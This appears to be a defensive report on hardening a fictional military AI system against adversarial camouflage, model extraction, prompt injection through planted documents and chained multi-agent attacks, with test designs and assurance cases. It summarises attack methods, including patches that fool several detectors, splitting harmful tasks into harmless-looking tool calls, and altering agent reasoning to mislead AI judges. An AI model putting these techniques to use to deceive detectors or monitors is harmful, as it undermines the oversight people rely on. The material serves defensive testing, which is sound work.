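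Successive frames show the camouflage pattern in the same light and from nearly the same direction, so detection tends to fail in all of them together. The average detection rate per frame is therefore not enough to predict how well a rule that requires detection in at least three of five frames will work. Suppose the detector finds a camouflaged truck in 30% of frames on average. If it finds the truck in every frame on 30% of passes and in none on the others, the rule reports the truck on 30% of passes. If it finds the truck in only one or two of the five frames on every pass, the rule never reports it. Other patterns of detection with the same average can give any reporting rate from 0 to 50%.

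False alarms also repeat across frames. A farm trailer that resembles a missile launcher will probably resemble one in all five frames, in which case the rule hardly helps.

Spreading the five looks over different directions and heights makes them less likely to fail together. In a test with printed patches, Zheng and colleagues found that defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch. Zhang and colleagues' clothes worked less well from the side, where the camera saw less of the pattern. Circling above a truck at a constant height may not help as much, because a pattern on the roof stays in full view, so the drone also needs a lower, slanting view.

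### Several sensors

Alder could add a thermal camera. If it finds the truck in 80% of single looks and its failures are independent of the ordinary camera's, the chance that at least one of them finds the truck is:

- 1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.86

If the two figures are right, shared failures can lower the combined chance of detection only to 0.80, because the thermal camera alone finds that share of the trucks. The greater danger is that the 0.8 comes from tests on untreated trucks, and an opponent who also insulates the engine cover might cut it to 0.3. The combined chance would then be 0.51 if the cameras failed independently, and 0.30 if they always failed together.

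Research on self-driving cars shows that one object can deceive several sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed objects that Cao and colleagues made in 2021 to deceive both a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The objects evaded every detector the team tested that combined the two sensors. The survey also lists a 2024 attack in which a single object deceived camera, lidar and radar. These tests concern road vehicles, so they don't give a success rate for a truck seen from the air.

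The rule for combining sensors also affects the false-alarm rate. If each sensor gives a false alarm on 1% of looks, accepting a detection from either one raises the rate to about 2%. Requiring a detection from both cuts it to 0.01% if errors are independent, but the chance of finding the camouflaged truck falls to 0.24.

An opponent may also create a false target that both sensors report. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that puts a false object in the same place in camera and lidar data, so each sensor seems to confirm the other. The researchers inserted the false data in software and did not build the attack hardware. *SoK* (2026), which used the same approach, warns that a real laser could overload the camera and make the false object less convincing.

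### A second model

Alder already plans to test a detector trained from a different base model. This will help less if the opponent designs a pattern to fool several models at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports patches that lowered accuracy on seven detectors, including some with a different structure from the model used to train the patches.

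Zhang and colleagues' clothes show the same effect with different defences on a single detector. When the clothes were designed to defeat only the undefended detector, the detector with each of the three best defences missed the wearer in 5% to 28% of frames. Zhang and colleagues then designed one outfit to defeat the undefended detector and two defended versions together. With the same three defences, the detector missed the wearer of this outfit in 65% to 83% of frames, although two of those defences had not been used in the design.

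A second model is most useful where the opponent can't capture it. Alder could run one at headquarters on the frames the drone sends home. But the drone's own detector currently selects those frames, so the second model may never receive images of a truck the detector misses. The drone should also send a random sample of frames.

### Acting on an uncertain detection

Alder should require stronger evidence when the consequences of acting on it are more serious. One detection can be enough to turn the camera or take another look. Before the drone reports an armoured vehicle, it should have detections from clearly different views, or from two sensors. If the report could start an operation, Alder's rule about a second kind of source still applies, and the approving officer should see the pictures as well as the label.

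When the drone detects nothing, it should report "nothing detected", with the area covered and the viewing conditions, and no program should change that to "area clear". The drone also needs a limit on how many times it goes back for another look. Otherwise an opponent could set out cheap decoys to keep it circling while a column passes elsewhere.

### What GARD and SABER set out to do

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. It created one of them, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), because existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). GARD's public tools include Armory, a testbed for running defences against known attacks in repeatable conditions (DARPA, 2021). GARD also further developed an existing software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and used APRICOT, a public set of photographs of real printed patches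 (ExecutiveGov, 2021). In March 2024, DARPA passed GARD's technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024).

These tools make defences easier to compare, but they don't show how a fielded system would fare. SABER, the later programme, is meant to test this. Its manager, Bastian (2025), told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. SABER forms a red team that combines physical objects, attacks on models, cyber operations and electronic warfare. In one exercise the team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and in another it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. Each exercise runs for nine months, with experiments at the end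 of months 1, 3, 6 and 9.

SABER scores the red team with this formula:

- R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the share of its normal speed that the ground vehicle keeps under attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. Counting the attacker's effort is sensible, but a single score can mislead. With equal weights, an attack that has no effect (P = 1) but takes almost no effort (T = C = 0.1) scores 2.5, the same as one that cuts the speed by 60% at moderate effort (P = T = C = 0.4). Alder should therefore report the three values separately.

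DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the programme assesses vulnerability and does not develop defences. The red team must consider several sensors and will work with different levels of access to the target. DARPA must approve any publication in advance, so outsiders may not see the most useful results. DARPA has since awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

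### A field test for Alder's drone

Alder can borrow SABER's schedule for its own test, which should use real trucks and the complete drone.

1. **Prepare the vehicles.** Use trucks of one type with four finishes: plain, ordinary camouflage, a random pattern and a printed pattern optimised against the detector. The random pattern is the control, so it should match the optimised one in colours and area. Include decoys, and civilian vehicles such as buses, ambulances and tractors.
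2. **Control the views.** Fly at three heights and from eight directions, with at least ten passes for each of the 24 combinations. Measure the range and angle in every frame and record the light and weather. Put all the vehicles in one scene and swap their positions between passes.
3. **Score whole passes.** Apply the real reporting rule and check which frames reach headquarters. Count how often the drone misses a treated truck on passes where it finds the plain one, since Alder's threat table defines success that way. Report each combination separately, and fly the worst one again, because ten passes can mislead.
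4. **Count false alarms.** Record every decoy or civilian vehicle that the drone reports as a military target, and how long each decoy delays it.
5. **Let the attackers revise.** Give them a copy of the drone, a description of its defences and the results of each round. They should have time to print new patterns before the next round.
6. **Retest every change.** If the designers retrain the detector, fly the old patterns again and let the attackers design new ones.

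Designers should set the limit on false alarms before the first flight, because they can always make the drone find more camouflaged trucks by accepting weaker detections. Suppose an area contains ten camouflaged trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. The drone finds three of the trucks and wrongly reports 1% of the civilian vehicles, or ten, as military targets, so 3 of its 13 reports are correct. If a lower threshold doubles the trucks found to six but raises the error rate to 5%, the drone wrongly reports 50 civilian vehicles, and only 6 of its 56 reports are correct.

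## Putting the defences into one system and deciding whether to field it

Alder's designers now have a defence against each of the four attacks. But an opponent can combine the attacks, and some of the defences interfere with each other, so the headquarters also has to judge the system as a whole before fielding it.

### One campaign, four attacks

The campaign below is a construction, like Alder itself, and no real one like it appears to be public.

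Over six months, the opponent copies the image classifier through 40 stolen partner accounts. They use the copy to design a pattern, which they apply to the roofs of a column of armoured vehicles. Alder's query budget would slow the copying, and a drone detector trained from a different base model might still recognise the vehicles. Neither defence helps if the opponent has captured a drone.

On the day of the attack, the drone flies over the column and reports "nothing detected". A view from a lower angle, a thermal camera or a second model at headquarters could reveal what the detector missed.

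An analyst knows that the vehicles have left their depot and asks the assistant where they went. A news site run by the opponent has published a story saying the unit went home by rail. The story contains no instructions, so the interpreter has nothing to block, and the assistant summarises it faithfully. Alder requires a second kind of source for such a claim, and the drone's failure to find anything seems to provide one. Alder can prevent this with a rule that "nothing detected" never counts as the second source.

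Meanwhile, an intruder who has spent months on the network triggers false alarms on healthy workstations. When the intruder moves towards the planning server, the officer who approves the agent's actions on servers is busy with these alarms and the missing column. The approval rule stops the agent from shutting down a vital server by mistake, but here it delays the server's defence. A deputy who can also give approval would help, as would one pre-approved action that is easy to undo, such as blocking traffic to the server from suspect workstations.

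Several of these defences can fail together because they depend on the same things. The classifier and the detector may share a base model, and the drone is both a sensor and a check on written reports. One officer may have to approve server actions, release summaries to partners and grant extra queries. Images, reports and approvals all travel over the network that the intruder is attacking. Designers can find these shared dependencies by listing the models, people, data and connections that each defence needs, then looking for anything that appears more than once.

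Because of these dependencies, testers can't just multiply the success rates of the separate attacks. Suppose that, tested separately, the pattern works 50% of the time, staff believe the false story 40% of the time and the intruder reaches the server 20% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 4% chance that the whole campaign succeeds. But if staff believe the story 80% of the time when the drone has found nothing, and the intruder succeeds 50% of the time when staff are distracted, the chance is 20%.

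### Experiments that chain attacks

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) tested part of such a chain by using copied models to design evasion attacks on the originals. When the copies were functionally equivalent to the originals, every attack that succeeded on a copy also worked on the original. An opponent who copied Alder's classifier by querying it would have a less exact copy and should expect fewer attacks to transfer.

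*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six agents. Attacks that passed instructions from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks through the coordinating agent succeeded 28% of the time. The attacks on the coordinator did the most damage per success because one compromised agent caused the whole system to fail. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker has to deceive the agent only once. The agent installs a program that contacts the attacker, and the later steps don't involve the agent, so monitoring only the agent would miss them.

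Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% when attacking either model alone.

An earlier attack can also make a later one harder. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested pairs of attacks on agents with memory. When it came first, an attack meant to make the agent use a tool without authorisation succeeded 70% of the time against Claude Opus and 50% against GPT-5.5. When it followed an attempt to steal credentials, it never succeeded against either model. Each sequence had only ten trials, but the drop is large enough to show that testers should try attacks in more than one order.

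None of these experiments combines physical camouflage, a false report and a network intrusion. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* presents the more complex threats to agents as hypotheses and tests only two attacks, both on image classifiers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) catalogues 284 attacks from 98 sources and concludes that single-layer defences are brittle, but its counts reflect what researchers have studied, not how often attacks happen. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) discusses an incident disclosed in July 2026, in which a chain of many thousands of actions crossed the infrastructure of two organisations. The incident shows that long chains are possible, but a success rate can't be estimated from a single case.

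### Where the defences conflict

Training a model to resist altered images can make it easier to copy. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) copied a classifier that reads house numbers, using both ordinary versions and versions hardened by this training. After 15,000 queries, the copy of the ordinary version matched the original's answers on 57.5% of test images, and the best copy of a hardened version matched on 65.8%. After 50,000 queries, the figures were 84.8% and 87.4%. The copies of hardened versions also inherited some of their resistance to altered images, which would give an opponent a more realistic target to practise on.

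*Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) tested the same conflict on four data sets. Hardening often made the copy agree more with the original, but on the more difficult data sets the two more often agreed on wrong answers. This still matters to Alder, because an opponent rehearsing evasion wants a copy that makes the same mistakes. Waheed and colleagues caution that weak training may explain the effect, and both studies used fairly simple classifiers. Alder should harden the drone's detector anyway, but repeat its copying test before hardening the classifier that partners can query.

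Returning only labels makes copying harder, but it also makes it harder to combine sensors. Suppose the classifier gives a 45% probability that an object is a truck, and a partner's thermal camera gives 90%. If the two are independent and a truck was as likely as not beforehand, their odds multiply:

- (0.45 / 0.55) × (0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 7.4, or a probability of about 88%

If a partner sees only labels, and one sensor reports a truck while the other doesn't, the partner has a tie. Alder can combine the scores at headquarters, where a small team is allowed to see them, but partners then have to send in their sensor data and wait for the result.

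The assistant's planner never sees leads in free text, so an analyst looking for the missing column must make a new request for each lead. If each request takes four minutes, following five leads takes 20 minutes, while the column keeps moving. The defence against planted text therefore delays the checks that Alder relies on to catch camouflage. A prepared list of searches for urgent questions would save some of this time, since the planner could run them without reading a document.

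Automatic restoration removes an intruder's program, but it also interrupts whoever is using the machine. An intruder could trigger a restoration on the workstation that displays the drone's video just as the column passes. Alder could exempt the machines that a current mission needs, but an intruder who learned which ones were exempt would hide there. It would be better to require a person's approval before restoring those machines and to have a spare ready.

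Retraining the drone's detector helps against new patterns but makes earlier test results outdated. Alder's field test needs at least 240 passes, which takes 30 days at eight passes a day. If Alder retrained the detector every month, each version would be due for replacement just as its test finished. Alder could retrain every three months and keep a shorter test for urgent changes, but it would then be exposed to a new pattern for longer. Mostafavi describes such conflicts more generally as tensions between security and speed, and between safety and autonomy.

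| Attack | Main architectural defence | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive network attacker | A policy trained against varied attackers, with fixed limits in separate software and a simple fallback | Possibly weaker defence against familiar attackers; delays when an action needs approval | Attacks that the simulator leaves out; an intruder who provokes the limits |
| Model extraction | Query budgets tied to flight records; labels only; a different base model for the drone | Less information for partners; analysts may run out of queries | A captured drone, which gives the opponent the detector itself |
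| Content-borne prompt injection | A planner that never reads untrusted text, and an interpreter that checks every action | Slower research and fewer finished tasks | False reports that contain no instructions |
| Adversarial camouflage | A hardened detector, several views and sensors, and limits on acting on one result | More flying time, equipment and computation | A new pattern that defeats every sensor, or conditions that nobody tested |
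| Combined campaign | Separate approvers and sources that don't share a model or network | More staff and equipment | A shared dependency that nobody noticed |

### Claims, evidence and arguments

An assurance case has three parts. The claim is a statement that must be true for the system to be acceptable, such as "planted text cannot make the assistant send an archive file outside". The evidence might be 300 failed attacks on a test copy. The argument is the reasoning for why those results apply to the assistant that analysts use, which may have more documents, a longer memory and newer tools.

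The argument is usually the weak part for agents, according to the August 2026 review of testing practice by Richard and colleagues. They extracted 240 practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They found eight assumptions behind the established methods and concluded that agents weaken all of them. The table applies each assumption to Alder.

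| What testers assume | How Alder's agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| They can define the relevant behaviour in advance | The assistant can combine tools in ways that nobody listed |
| They can specify the inputs | The assistant helps choose which documents it reads |
| The connected systems stay the same | A partner adds a new data feed after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent | Memory from one trial can affect the next |
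| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory grows while the version number stays the same |
| The objective stays the same | An agent reorders its priorities as the battle changes |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | The drone's error makes a false report more convincing |
| A person can supervise the agent | The officer has only seconds to judge each request |

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims that such a system is safe or reliable. They propose ten narrower claims that testing might support if the methods mature:

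- Three concern what testers can specify: a limited role for the agent, a way to recognise unsafe steps even when the final answer looks acceptable, and enforceable rules for high-consequence actions.
- Three concern change over time: distinguishing a real change in behaviour from normal variation, finding its cause, and correcting it quickly enough for the mission.
- Four concern groups of agents: testing the assembled group, observing what its members pass to each other, tracing failures to their source, and detecting behaviour that appears only in the group.

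None of the ten covers whether a person can supervise the agent effectively, because that requires studies of operators, which the review did not cover. This is a large gap for Alder because many of its defences end with an officer's approval. The review also inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and did not test them in the field. Classified programmes may already have better methods.

### One claim for each attack

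Alder's claims should be narrow enough for a test to prove them wrong. The percentages here are examples.

- **Adaptive network attacker.** An attacker who has practised 2,400 times on a copy of the defender reaches the planning server in at most 5% of simulated campaigns. The agent never isolates more than 19 workstations in a day without approval. Alder's current limit of ten an hour doesn't ensure this, because an intruder could provoke 20 isolations in two hours. The evidence comes from newly trained attackers, and the weakest step in the argument is from the simulator to the real network.
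- **Model extraction.** An opponent with 40 accounts and 144,000 photographs can't use a copy of the classifier to design a pattern that makes the drone miss a vehicle on more than half of the passes where it finds an untreated one. The evidence is a full rehearsal, from the first query to the printed pattern. The argument fails if the opponent captures a drone.
- **Content-borne prompt injection.** Nothing the assistant reads can make it send archive material outside the headquarters. The evidence comes from sending forbidden actions directly to the interpreter. The argument is comparatively strong because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but the claim doesn't cover false reports, which need a separate one.
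- **Adversarial camouflage.** At the tested heights and in dry daylight, the drone misses a treated truck on at most half of the passes where it finds an untreated one. The evidence is the field test. The weakest step is from the red team's patterns to those that an opponent designs later.

### Deciding whether to field the system

Before testing, the fielding authority should set the pass marks and the definitions of success in Alder's threat table, and record who may change them.

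The red team should work outside the design team's chain of command, and the final report should list the resources it had. For Alder, these could be three months, 40 accounts, 144,000 photographs, 1,000 planted documents, 2,400 practice intrusions and one captured drone. The red team needs to adapt its attacks after each failure. *AgentLAB* (2026) does this with software that splits a harmful task into tool calls that look harmless on their own, then rewrites its prompts when progress stalls. *SynChain* (2026) tests attack chains of up to five stages under four defence set-ups, including one with no defence.

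Alder can't stage the combined campaign hundreds of times. Testers can instead test each link many times, assuming the earlier links succeeded, then run a few complete exercises with the real staff. They should score the attacks from records of what the agents did. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, increased the false-positive rates of AI judges by up to 90%.

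**What zero successes proves.** Suppose the red team makes 300 independent attempts to plant instructions and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

- (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

1% is about 200 times the 0.005% that Alder's designers could accept per planted document, so even a perfect result in this test would fall far short of what Alder needs.

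The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts are 30 tricks, each reworded ten times, and the rewordings make no difference, there are 30 independent attempts and the limit rises to 9.5%. Earlier attempts can also affect later ones through the agent's memory. Testers can clear the memory before each attempt, but then the result describes an agent with an empty memory, so they should repeat the test with the memory of an agent that has been in use for months.

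Even if the attempts were independent, the 1% figure applies only to the kinds of attack that the red team sampled. An attack unlike any of the 300 attempts could work every time.

The approving authority can grant an agent some powers and refuse others. Alder might let the assistant search the archive but keep its message function off. Braga and colleagues similarly propose giving an agent the most freedom in administrative work and limiting it to alerts and suggestions at the tactical level.

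**Monitoring.** Alder should freeze a copy of each agent when it passes and regularly run that copy on a sample of live inputs, as Richard and colleagues describe. If the two versions start to give different answers, the fielded one has changed in use. The comparison won't reveal a weakness that both share. Alder should also record how often officers reject a request and how long they take to decide, two measures that Braga and colleagues propose. A rising approval rate may mean either that the agent has improved or that officers have stopped checking.

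Each test result should expire after a set period, perhaps six months. It should expire earlier if Alder changes a model, adds a tool or data source, loses a drone or sees an unexplained change in behaviour. To avoid repeating every test after a small update, the authority can approve a limited range of changes in advance. When a result expires, the agent should lose the powers that depended on it until it passes a new test.

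Staff should regularly practise working manually without each agent in turn, and occasionally without all four, because a network attack could disable them together. Alder's threat table allows an hour to switch to a fallback. If staff can't switch within the hour during an exercise, the system isn't ready, however well the agents performed.

One named officer should sign for the remaining risk after reviewing the claims, the untested conditions and the expiry dates. That officer needs the authority to switch an agent off without asking the programme that built it. When the officer leaves the post, the approval should lapse unless the successor reviews the evidence and signs again.
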